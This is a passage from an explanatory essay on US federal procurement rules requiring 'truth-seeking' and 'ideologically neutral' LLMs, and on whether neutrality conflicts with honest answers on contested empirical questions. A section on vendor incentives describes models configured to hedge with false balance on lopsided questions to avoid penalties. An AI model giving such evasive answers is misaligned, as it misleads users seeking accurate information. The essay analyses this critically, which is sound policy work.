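# Government neutrality requirements for AI and honesty on contested empirical questions

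## The US procurement rules and the models they cover

The Unbiased AI Principles require the large language models that US federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. President Donald Trump set out the two principles in a July 2025 executive order, and the agencies have since turned them into guidance and contract terms. The rules apply only to purchases, so they place no duty on a developer that never sells to the government. But developers that do sell to it generally offer agencies versions of their commercial models, so a change made for the government may also reach other customers.

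On most questions, such as the boiling point of water, a model can easily be both neutral and honest. This is harder on contested empirical questions, where political groups disagree about how the world is rather than how it should be. One example is whether a particular tax cut paid for itself. Sometimes the evidence makes one answer much more probable than the others. An honest reply will then suit one side better than the other, and it may not be neutral in the sense the government requires. That depends largely on the wording of the rules, which has changed several times, and on how the model arrives at its answers.

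### How a language model arrives at a political answer

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts text. It computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a passage, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce their replies this way. The White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025) defines an LLM more loosely, as a generative AI model trained on large and varied data that can respond to users in natural language.

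A model generates its answers using its parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers that start out random, rather than retrieving answers someone wrote by hand. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer runs trillions of words through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. If a user then asks whether a tax cut paid for itself, the model could answer in the style of a budget report, a newspaper column, a campaign speech or a forum argument, because its training data included all of them. The style depends on how the user words the question and how much of each kind of text the developer included. A developer with no view on taxes can still change which style is most likely by removing forum posts from the training data or repeating encyclopedia articles in it.

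Post-training is further training on preferred answers. People write sample replies, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Then a person, or often another AI model following written guidelines, compares two replies to the same question and picks the better one. The developer trains the model to produce replies more like the ones picked. Post-training largely determines whether a model answers political questions directly, lists viewpoints or declines to answer.

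A mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. Suppose raters prefer a hedged answer about the tax cut to a direct one 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and the model gave each equally often before this stage. In the standard mathematical treatment, the target of training is the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, where β is a setting that holds the model near its starting point. With β at 0.1, a common value, the target is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model would hedge in about 98% of its replies. Real training runs don't reach this target exactly, but the direction is clear enough. The evidence on the tax cut affects the result only as far as the raters or their guidelines reward accuracy.

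The last layer is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the developer, or a company reselling the model, places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It doesn't change the model's parameters. A single line telling the model to present the main positions on any political topic without taking one could turn a direct answer on the tax cut into a survey of opinion, and the developer could add or delete that line in minutes. Companies also add filters that block certain requests or replies, and search tools that paste documents into the conversation for the model to use.

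A political slant can therefore enter at any of these points, whether or not anyone intends it, and a reader who sees only the reply cannot tell where it entered. This is one reason the government's rules deal so much with how developers build and configure their models, as well as with what the models produce.

### The executive order

Trump signed the order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025. It instructs agency heads to buy only LLMs whose developers followed the two principles. One of them, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful when users want facts or analysis. The model must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory".

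The rules address ideological neutrality in two sentences. The first calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The second forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user has prompted those judgments or can readily see them, so a developer may build in a viewpoint if it does so openly.

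Trump gave three examples of what he wanted to prevent. One AI model had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Another would not make images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races. A third had asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first is a plain factual error, the second is unequal treatment of similar requests, and the third is a moral judgment. None involves a contested empirical question on which the evidence strongly favors one side. The order's definition of DEI comes closer because it includes both the distortion of facts about race or sex and the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, whose existence and extent researchers study with data.

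Two of the three examples are about pictures, but the binding part of the order covers only models that respond in natural language. Trump left it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, to say when agencies should extend the principles to other kinds of AI.

OMB also had to write the guidance for LLMs within 120 days. The order required the guidance to account for technical limits, avoid over-prescription and leave vendors room to comply in different ways. Vendors had to be allowed to meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and where practicable the guidance was to avoid requiring them to disclose model weights (the trained parameters). Every later federal contract for an LLM would have to contain terms on the principles, including one that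 makes the vendor pay for removing a model that fails to comply with them.

### OMB's memorandum

OMB issued the guidance on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the 120-day deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which officials usually cite as M-26-04, is a memorandum from OMB's director to all executive departments and agencies. It repeats both principles almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI".

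The requirements apply to any LLM an agency procures, whether sold alone or built into other software, and regardless of how the agency plans to deploy or modify it. For models that an agency gets free under an open-source licence, Vought recommended checks before use but did not apply the full requirements. The requirements do not cover AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Agencies are to follow the guidance for image, voice and other generative tools where practicable.

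Vought set two levels of disclosure. At the minimum, an agency must ask every vendor for

- an acceptable use policy, which tells customers what they may and may not do with the product;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the model and what risks it found;
- tutorials, guides or similar resources for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

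Most large developers already publish the first three for their commercial customers. The enhanced level covers how a model was built and how it operates in much more detail. An agency may use this level when the planned use seems to need it, and Vought singled out public-facing models. The agency can ask what the developer did in pre-training and post-training that affects factual accuracy. It can also ask for the system prompts, especially the parts on how to respond when information is incomplete, contradictory or open to individual interpretation. It can ask about filters, any training done abroad, and changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign regulator. Resellers must disclose any controls they added to someone else's model.

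The enhanced level also covers test results. Vought's example of a bias evaluation is a paired-prompt test, in which the tester sends a model mirrored requests from opposing sides of a political topic and compares the two answers. He also listed benchmark scores for honesty and accuracy, including scores that compare ambiguous questions with straightforward ones. The government's guidance therefore includes measures of both even treatment and accuracy, but it sets no pass mark for either and no rule for a model that does well on one and badly on the other. Each agency must obtain enough information to judge compliance for itself.

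Vought acknowledged in a footnote that the two principles will not matter equally everywhere. He gave the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which truth-seeking will probably be more relevant than neutrality.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a process for reporting violations. They had to include terms on the principles in new solicitations immediately. They were to add these terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before using an option to extend them. The memorandum expires after two years, on December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

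### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts from which other agencies can order, so its standard terms reach those agencies too. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) dates GSA's first draft of an AI clause to January 2026. The version that drew wide attention followed on March 6.

That draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), dealt mostly with data, ownership and security, and put the Unbiased AI Principles near the end. It required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems complied. In other respects the draft was stricter than the order. It applied the principles to AI systems in general, while the order covers only LLMs. It repeated the ban on intentionally encoded judgments but left out the exception for judgments that the user has prompted or can see. It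 also barred systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the company's discretionary policies. Some developers have their models decline politically controversial requests, and the draft would have made it hard to sell models that do this to the government.

GSA published a new draft on June 17, 2026. Its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments until August 3 and left open whether a formal regulation or a quicker route would follow. GSA had made many changes in response to industry. The new clause applied only where an LLM processed government data, and according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it exempted LLMs embedded in common products such as word processors. GSA also dropped the rule against refusals.

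*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) identifies the neutrality principles as the one area where the June text was stricter than the March text. GSA removed the words "commercial efforts", so a contractor would have to "ensure" compliance. It also removed the mention of DEI, leaving a ban on favouring ideological dogmas of any kind. The most concrete addition, quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, is a list of ways a contractor might embed a partisan judgment. The list covers nearly every point at which a developer can shape a political answer: the selection of training data, fine-tuning (a form of post-training), the reference documents a search tool supplies, system prompts and other configuration.

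The text that took effect in the autumn retreats from most of this. GSA issued it at the end of September as a class deviation, which is a departure from the codified regulation for a whole category of contracts, in a new version of an existing memorandum, RGO-2026-01. Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, had signed the first version in January, when the part on information technology contained internal approval rules but no AI clause. According to Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, contracting officers may use such a deviation immediately and must use it from its effective date, and it remains in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. The AI clause's effective date was October 19, 2026.

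Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quotes the policy's new central sentence, which requires a contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to respond to factual questions and to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The policy keeps the duty to acknowledge uncertainty and states it with a separate "must". It drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments and nearly every use of the phrase "unbiased AI principles".

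| Text | Effort required of the contractor | Wording on facts | Wording on neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No standard of effort; agencies may buy only compliant LLMs | Truthful; historical accuracy, science and objectivity first; uncertainty acknowledged | Neutral and nonpartisan; no "dogmas such as DEI"; no intentionally encoded judgments unless prompted or visible |
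| GSA draft, March 2026 | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Same, for all AI systems | Same, with DEI named; no exception for prompted or visible judgments |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | "Ensure" compliance | Same, for LLMs that process government data | DEI no longer named; ban on embedding judgments, with a list of methods |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" | Accuracy, science and objectivity; uncertainty acknowledged | No general duty; government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

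Two parts of the neutrality requirement remain. The government reserves the right to run automated tests on the model, including for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase GSA kept from the March draft. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that contractors must still hand over, on request, their documentation and testing methods relating to the "unbiased AI principles", although GSA has cut its list of those principles.

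According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, the clause applies when the government buys an LLM, a chatbot, an agentic system (one that carries out tasks in several steps) or something similar, provided that the LLM is a material feature and handles government data. The clause now expressly covers document and productivity tools that contain an LLM, which partly reverses the June exemption. It does not cover a contractor's purely internal use of an LLM. GSA planned to add the clause on November 6 to its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies order, and a formal rulemaking is still to come.

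### The Energy Department and the Pentagon

Other departments have written their own terms and have not followed GSA's retreat. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 letter to its contracting officers, took effect immediately and has no expiry date. It covers contracts in which an AI system or an LLM is a predominant part of what the department is buying. The letter restates the two principles much as OMB worded them, but the attached contract clause defines them anew.

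The department defines truth-seeking as being "oriented toward" factual, grounded and accurate outputs, with documented limitations. Under its definition of neutrality, a model's default behaviour must not "systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or "viewpoint". Unlike the order's second sentence, which depends on what a developer intends, this definition of neutrality applies to how the model behaves, regardless of intent. It also protects every "viewpoint", which could include a mistaken view about a matter of fact. It therefore comes closer than any other federal text to conflicting directly with truth-seeking when the evidence strongly favours one side.

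The clause is also more specific about testing. Contractors must run documented evaluations for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using paired prompts and ambiguous questions where feasible, and repeat them every year unless the department sets another interval. They must pass the clause on to subcontractors at every tier. Management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories, are exempt for now. The department said that applying the policy to basic and applied research raises complications, and promised further guidance.

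The Pentagon's instructions came on October 20, 2026, one day after GSA's softer clause took effect. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a memorandum from John Tenaglia, who heads defence pricing, contracting and acquisition policy, to the acquisition leaders of the Army, Navy and Air Force, several commands and the defence agencies. Tenaglia told them that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but left them considerable freedom in how to comply. The attachments are templates that each office can adapt to the context and risk of a purchase: a form for choosing how much transparency to require, standard language telling vendors what documents to submit, and contract terms to enforce the principles.

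### What is in force, and for whom

Despite GSA's softer wording, the executive order still requires agency heads to buy only LLMs that meet both principles, a limit on GSA's freedom that the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman pointed out to Will. Vought's memorandum, in force until December 2027, also requires terms on the principles in every new solicitation or order for an LLM. GSA's clause keeps the truth-seeking half largely intact but omits most of the neutrality half, so an agency that orders a chatbot through a GSA contract would seem to need further terms to satisfy OMB. A vendor may face different neutrality wording for the same model at the Energy Department and the Pentagon, and almost none in GSA's standard clause.

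The order told OMB to make exceptions for national security systems "as appropriate", and OMB exempted them altogether while encouraging agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The Energy Department's letter does the same. The statutory definition covers systems for intelligence work, the command of forces and weapons, among others, but excludes routine business such as payroll, logistics and personnel. An Army office that buys a model to help with personnel paperwork must therefore apply the principles, but a model that is part of a weapon system is exempt.

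The order gives no one outside government a right to enforce it. A citizen who thinks an agency's chatbot slants its answers about taxes or crime can complain, but cannot use the order to sue the agency or the developer.

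## What the wording demands and who enforces it

Neither the executive order nor OMB's memorandum defines "neutral", so whether an honest answer can break the rules depends largely on how agencies interpret the word. Political philosophers have long argued over whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ways of life, and their distinctions help in reading the order.

### Three senses of neutrality

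In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls distinguished between neutral aims and neutral effects. A state is neutral in its aims if it does nothing intended to favour one religion or moral outlook over another. To be neutral in its effects, it would also have to avoid making any outlook more likely to gain followers, or compensate the others. Rawls thought a just state could have neutral aims but neutral effects were impracticable, because any set of institutions helps some ways of life last while others fade. For example, if a law lets people leave any church freely, some churches will lose more members than others, even if nobody intended that.

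Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), found both ideas inadequate and proposed neutrality of treatment, which concerns how far a state accommodates each group. Suppose a town gives grants to Catholic youth clubs and overlooks Muslim ones because a clerk copied an old list. Nobody meant to favour Catholics, but the town treated the clubs unequally. If it then pays every club the same amount per child, the treatment is equal, though the Catholic clubs may still get more money because more children attend them.

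For language models the three senses become:

- **Neutrality of aim:** the developer does not intend to favour a political side.
- **Neutrality of treatment:** the model applies the same standards of evidence, effort and tone whichever side a claim helps.
- **Neutrality of outcome:** the answers favour, agree with or please each side equally.

Suppose the evidence strongly indicates that a particular tax cut did not pay for itself, and a model's answer reflects that. The model can be neutral in aim, if its developer trained it only for accuracy. It can also be neutral in treatment, if it would have given the opposite answer just as plainly had the budget figures supported it. It is not neutral in outcome, because the answer favors opponents of the tax cut.

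Rawls and Patten wrote about disagreements over how to live, and their arguments don't automatically apply to disagreements over facts. Rawls allowed citizens and officials to rely on scientific conclusions in political argument, provided they were not controversial. He said little about findings that scientists largely accept but politicians dispute, which are the findings at issue here.

### The order, clause by clause

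The Trump administration's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) allows agency heads to buy only LLMs "developed in accordance with" the two principles. That wording concerns the developer's conduct, which fits neutrality of aim. But the section on contract terms requires the purchased LLM itself to comply. A developer with scrupulous aims could still deliver a model that leans to one side, and it is unclear from the order whether that model would comply.

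The ban on "intentionally" encoding partisan or ideological judgments concerns the developer's intent, so a slant that a model picked up from its training text without the developer's knowledge does not breach it. A slant that the developer foresaw but did not seek is a harder case. For example, a developer might remove forum posts from the training data because they are badly written, knowing from its own tests that this will shift the model's political answers. In some areas of law, people intend a result if they know it is practically certain to follow, whether or not they want it. The order doesn't specify whether that applies here.

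The ban on tools that "manipulate responses" could refer to the developer's intent, since a tool has no aims of its own. It could also refer to a pattern in the model's behaviour, such as requiring stronger evidence for conservative claims than for progressive ones, which would be a breach even if nobody planned it. On either reading, manipulating a response means steering it away from what it would otherwise have been, which would be an odd description of an answer that simply follows the evidence.

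No clause in the order requires a model to agree with each party equally often or to leave each equally satisfied. The phrase "neutral, nonpartisan tools" could suggest neutrality of outcome on its own, but the rest of the sentence narrows it to tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of dogma. The Energy Department's definition, which protects every "viewpoint", comes closer to requiring neutrality of outcome.

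The order also exempts judgments that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user", so a model may write a speech in favour of gun control for a user who asks for one. The exception also permits a disclosed slant, since the Trump administration describes the clause as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments". A company could therefore publish a specification saying its model follows the national science academies on scientific questions, and an agency that considered those academies biased would struggle to call this a hidden judgment.

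This exception applies only to the ban on encoding judgments, not to the separate ban on manipulating responses. It also doesn't apply to the truth-seeking requirement, so a vendor cannot excuse a false answer by announcing it in advance. And documents held by a contracting officer are not obviously "readily accessible" to a member of the public using the agency's chatbot.

### Whether the two principles contradict each other

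The argument that no model can satisfy both principles has four premises:

1. On some contested empirical questions, the evidence strongly favours one answer.
2. Truth-seeking requires the model to give that answer when a user asks.
3. The answer favours one political side.
4. Neutrality forbids answers that favour one political side.

The first premise is hard to deny, and the third is true in the ordinary sense that one side would gladly quote the answer and the other would not. The second mostly holds. Under the order, models "shall be truthful" and are to acknowledge uncertainty only where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This does not permit false balance when the evidence is lopsided. An agency could reply that information is nearly always incomplete, but if that justified hedging on everything, little would remain of the duty to be truthful.

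The fourth premise is the weak one, because it is true only if neutrality means neutrality of outcome, and the order's text gives that reading very little support. Lawyers also usually prefer a reading that lets every part of a document take effect, and the outcome reading would make the two principles impossible to satisfy together. As written, a developer can comply with both by aiming at accuracy and having its model hold both sides' claims to the same standard.

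The argument that they conflict in practice starts with the order's definition of DEI, which covers the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism, both of which are partly matters of fact. OMB's version of the principles leaves DEI out, but officials who want to know what the president meant by "ideological dogmas" will find these concepts listed in the order's preamble.

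### A worked example: unconscious bias in hiring

Suppose a personnel officer asks an agency's model whether unconscious bias causes racial discrimination in hiring. The evidence comes from two largely separate bodies of research.

Researchers test for hiring discrimination directly by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Quillian, Pager, Hexel and Midtbøen (2017) pooled American field experiments going back to 1989 and found that white applicants received on average 36% more callbacks than Black applicants with the same qualifications. The gap had not clearly shrunk over that time. Kline, Rose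 and Walters ran the largest such experiment, *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sending about 83,000 applications to more than 100 very large companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by about 2 percentage points, and the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. A name can signal social class as well as race, and these studies measure callbacks rather than job offers, but a callback gap of some size is among the better-replicated findings in social science.

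The evidence on unconscious bias is much weaker. Psychologists usually measure it with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort faces and words into categories. Many people sort faster when white faces share a key with pleasant words. But a person's scores on different days correlate only moderately, at about 0.5. A review by Greenwald and colleagues (2009), who included some of the test's inventors, put the correlation between scores on the Black-white test and behaviour at about 0.24. Oswald and colleagues (2013), critics of the test, put it at about 0.15, which would mean that scores explain only about 2% of the variation in behaviour. Forscher and colleagues (2019) combined 492 studies of ways to change people's scores and found little sign that changing the scores changed what people did.

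An honest summary would say that employers on average still treat otherwise identical applicants differently by race, and that the size of the difference varies greatly between companies. It would also say that nobody knows how much of the gap comes from unconscious bias, because existing tests for it predict individual behaviour poorly. Progressives would probably prefer the part about employers, and conservatives the part about the tests.

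This summary should not breach the order. It discusses unconscious bias without assuming it explains anything, and "incorporation" of a concept more naturally means building it into a model as a premise. Leaving out the hiring experiments would arguably be worse under the order's terms, since its definition of DEI also includes "the suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex". A model would be more likely to breach the order if it called the callback gap "systemic racism" without explanation, because that phrase is on the order's list and many people associate it with a political theory. The model could avoid this risk by reporting the same numbers without the label.

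A vendor has less reason to feel safe, because an official who sees the hiring figures may flag the answer as ideological. The vendor would then have to defend it by explaining the difference between discussing a concept and incorporating it. Nobody is likely to flag the criticism of the test, so the risk falls mostly on the hiring figures, even though an accurate answer includes both. How much this matters depends on the penalties.

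### Penalties and who applies them

Each agency's contracting officers, rather than a central body, decide whether a model is neutral, using the vendor's documents, complaints from the agency's staff and any tests the government runs. Agencies may therefore end up with different definitions. Harper reports that the Pentagon's October memorandum recommends defining key terms in contract language but lets each office adapt the templates.

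Vought told agencies to identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The termination also goes on a record that other agencies consult before awarding contracts. Under the order, if the contract is terminated after the vendor has had a reasonable period to fix the problem, the vendor pays to remove the model.

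The word "material" also matters under the False Claims Act, under which anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. A private person, often an employee, can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The order gives outsiders no right to sue, but a vendor that certifies its model as neutral while its own tests show otherwise might face such a case. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that labelling a term material does not settle whether it is material under the Act. In *SuperValu* (2023) it held that whether a company acted knowingly depends on what it actually believed, so a vendor cannot escape liability merely because a vague rule could be read innocently. An honest mistake about what "neutral" means is not fraud, but the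 vendor might have to show in court that the mistake was honest.

GSA's drafts would have let it test models without telling vendors what the tests contained. In March, GSA proposed that it could assess models at any time with its own benchmarks, which would be government data that it had no duty to disclose. It could suspend a model until the vendor fixed any problem the tests found. According to Pullin and colleagues, the June draft still allowed unannounced tests and required GSA to reveal its methods only when it cited bias as the reason for an adverse action.

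### Why a vendor might hedge

A vague rule with a large penalty gives a vendor a reason to make its model less direct on lopsided questions. As an invented example, suppose a vendor has $6 million of work left on a $10 million order, and removing the model would cost it another $2.5 million. Termination would then cost the vendor $8.5 million. If direct answers on political topics carry a 2% chance of leading to termination and hedged answers a 0.5% chance, hedging saves an expected $127,500 (1.5% of $8.5 million). Even a small saving can make hedging worthwhile, because an agency that mostly uses its model to summarise documents would hardly notice a few vague replies about taxes.

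The result depends on direct answers being riskier than hedged ones. If agencies punished false balance as readily as slant, hedging would no longer be safer. The truth-seeking requirement in principle gives them grounds to do so, but false balance is harder to prove. Anyone who dislikes a direct conclusion can spot it at once, while a hedged answer may consist entirely of true sentences. "Some economists believe the tax cut paid for itself" is true even if only three do. Hedging is also easy to produce, since a line in the system prompt or a slight preference among raters can cause it.

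This prediction is based on incentives, and other incentives work against it. Commercial customers tend to dislike evasive models, and they matter more to most large developers than any one agency does. A developer could also use a separate configuration for government, which would limit hedged answers to where the penalty applies.

### Industry's objections

Companies that sell software to the government attacked the June draft on similar grounds. BSA's *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026), written for a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, called the unbiased AI requirements infeasible. Its complaints included:

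- "Neutral" and "nonpartisan" are too unclear for engineers to turn into technical measures, and no measure can stop users from eliciting a slanted reply.
- Models produce their answers from probabilities, so no vendor can guarantee factual accuracy.
- Undisclosed tests, differing from agency to agency, would leave vendors unable to design a compliant product.
- Liability for false claims and removal costs should not rest on so subjective a finding.
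- Compliance could make models less accurate, which could itself produce biased results.

BSA wanted GSA to ask only for commercially reasonable efforts and to rely on widely accepted public benchmarks. The draft also required vendors to detect and reduce bias, which BSA thought contradicted the neutrality principle because it read that principle as suggesting that vendors could not filter outputs. This seems wrong, because a filter that catches slanted answers from both sides by the same standard encodes no partisan judgment, at least if neutrality means neutrality of aim or treatment. BSA's members also have an obvious interest in lighter terms, and BSA gave no measurements to support its claim about accuracy. Its complaint about unclear words is stronger, since the government itself uses "neutral" in ways that support different tests.

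Smaller developers raised another problem with the June draft, which bans intentionally embedding partisan judgments through methods such as training data selection. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) argued that nearly every LLM would violate this ban, because every developer selects its training data intentionally. That reads the ban too broadly, since a vendor can choose data intentionally without intending to embed a partisan judgment. ACT has a stronger argument about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and adapt. A small company that builds on one can't audit what the original developer intended, so it can't honestly certify that nobody embedded a partisan judgment on purpose.

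ACT also objected that the draft set no minimum time to correct a violation before termination, although Crowell & Moring note that it did require written notice and a chance to cure. ACT accepted that publishing the exact test questions would let vendors train their models to pass them. It asked instead for a high-level description of the benchmarks, fixed when the parties sign the contract. This would address most of the uncertainty without revealing the questions.

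Resellers and platform companies objected to being held responsible for models they did not build. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes a contractors' coalition saying that such companies cannot "guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which offers other companies' models through its platform, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

### The administration's case and its critics

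The Trump administration presents neutrality as a means to accuracy. It argues that ideology built into a model distorts its output, and that DEI in particular "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes". The order's example of a model that changed the race of popes and Vikings supports this, because removing the instruction that caused those errors would have made the model both more neutral and more accurate. The argument doesn't apply to a true answer that happens to suit one side, because removing that answer would make the model less accurate.

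Supporters can also argue that people who think an agency's chatbot favours the other party will not rely on it, even for nonpolitical matters. Vought presented his memorandum as a way of "increasing trust" in AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. The government is also acting as a customer. Under the order, it should hesitate to regulate what private companies sell to each other, but it has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda.

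The reply to the charge that the rules are heavy-handed is that they mostly require disclosure. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* describes OMB's memorandum in much the same way. Most of the documents it requires at minimum are already public, and it sets no pass mark. Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum as too light because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny.

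Disclosure satisfies only the ban on hidden judgments, and an agency can use what a vendor discloses as evidence that the model manipulates its responses. A vendor that publishes a candid evaluation showing a slight lean may be worse off than one that publishes little.

Civil-liberties groups worry most about who decides what counts as ideology. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports testing models for bias but says she does not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears that an agency could label some content ideological and refuse to work with a company on that basis.

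The constitutional version of this worry rests on the First Amendment, which bars the government from punishing private speakers for their views. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said the government may not change how private platforms select speech merely to achieve its own idea of ideological balance. Whether a model's answers count as its developer's speech remains unsettled. The government also has more freedom when it spends its own money. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court let it decide what speech to pay for, and in *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) it accepted standards for arts grants that would have been too vague for a criminal law. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), it struck down a funding condition that reached beyond the funded programme by requiring groups to adopt the government's view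 of prostitution as their own.

The constitutional objection is therefore much stronger when a vendor cannot comply in its government product alone. A special system prompt for federal users affects only what the government bought. But few developers would train a separate model for the government, so a rule about the selection of training data affects the model that every customer uses.

A vague standard can also hide an unlawful motive, such as retaliation. ACT cited the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, as evidence that arbitrary decisions are a real risk. That dispute was about limits on military and surveillance uses of the model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found one designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk to be unconstitutional retaliation for its speech, while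 an appeals court upheld another made under a different law.

### How far the October clause meets the objections

GSA's October clause gives industry much of what it asked for, though only in contracts that use GSA's terms.

| Objection to the drafts | What the October clause does |
|---|---|
| Vendors cannot "ensure" truthful, neutral answers | Asks for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers |
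| "Partisan or ideological judgments" is too vague | Drops the ban, but keeps tests for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Vendors cannot know what the tests measure | Lets the government test for any "other factors" it chooses |
| Removal costs are unpredictable | Caps them at 25% of the affected order after termination for cause |
| Suspension is too easy | Allows suspension "at any time", without the June draft's time limit |
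| Contractors answer for other companies' models | Asks for "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors; passes duties down only to those that handle government data |

The new wording also weakens the incentive to hedge, because without a general duty of neutrality an official has less ground for penalising a direct answer. The duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy remains. Will reports that a contractor must still tell the government within seven days about any material change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says that material violations of the clause must be reported within 72 hours. An agency that dislikes a model's answers can also stop using it without having to prove a breach.

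Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Will that the shorter text offers less opportunity for political abuse. He added that an administration could still interpret "accuracy" and "objectivity" broadly enough to pressure a vendor. GSA removed the neutrality language, but a contracting officer can still add it to the terms of a single order.

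## Separating disputes of fact from disputes of value

An officer who adds a neutrality term to a federal order has to know which questions the term covers. Most people would want a government chatbot to be neutral about abortion. Contested empirical questions are harder to classify because they have right and wrong answers, even though people argue about them the way they argue about abortion.

### Facts, values, policies and words

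A question is empirical if some possible observation would make one answer more probable than another, and it is contested if political groups tend to give different answers. Whether a tax cut paid for itself is a contested empirical question. The answer depends on how much revenue the government collected and how much it would have collected without the cut, though economists can only estimate the second figure.

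A value question is one that people could still disagree about even if they agreed on every relevant fact. For example, two people can accept the same forecast of climate damage in 2100 and disagree about how much people today should give up to prevent it.

Most questions that legislators vote on involve both facts and values. Journell, in the education magazine *Kappan*, gives the example of when to end a pandemic shutdown. He treats that question as open because reasonable people can take very different positions on it. But he treats the severity of COVID-19 as settled, so in his view a student who calls it no more dangerous than flu is wrong.

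People can also treat a whole policy as settled because one relevant fact is settled. Journell would not present laws that restrict which bathrooms transgender people may use as open to debate, because he finds no data to support the claim that their access endangers the public. If he is right about the data, the safety claim fails, but that doesn't settle whether the laws are justified. Some supporters appeal to privacy instead, and how much privacy should count is a value question.

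Other disputes are about what a word means. In the summer of 2022, official figures showed US output falling for two quarters in a row, and politicians argued about whether the country was in a recession. Republicans mostly relied on the rule of thumb that two such quarters make a recession, while the White House pointed to the broader measures used by the economists who officially date recessions. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed testing such cases by banning the word and seeing what disagreement is left. In this case little was left, since both sides accepted the published figures. A model can report the figures and explain which answer each definition gives.

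### The evidence on warming, rent control and the minimum wage

The evidence on contested empirical questions ranges from overwhelming to thin. Whether humans are causing global warming, how rent control affects housing supply and how minimum wages affect jobs are questions that cover much of that range, and the answers do not all support the same party's positions.

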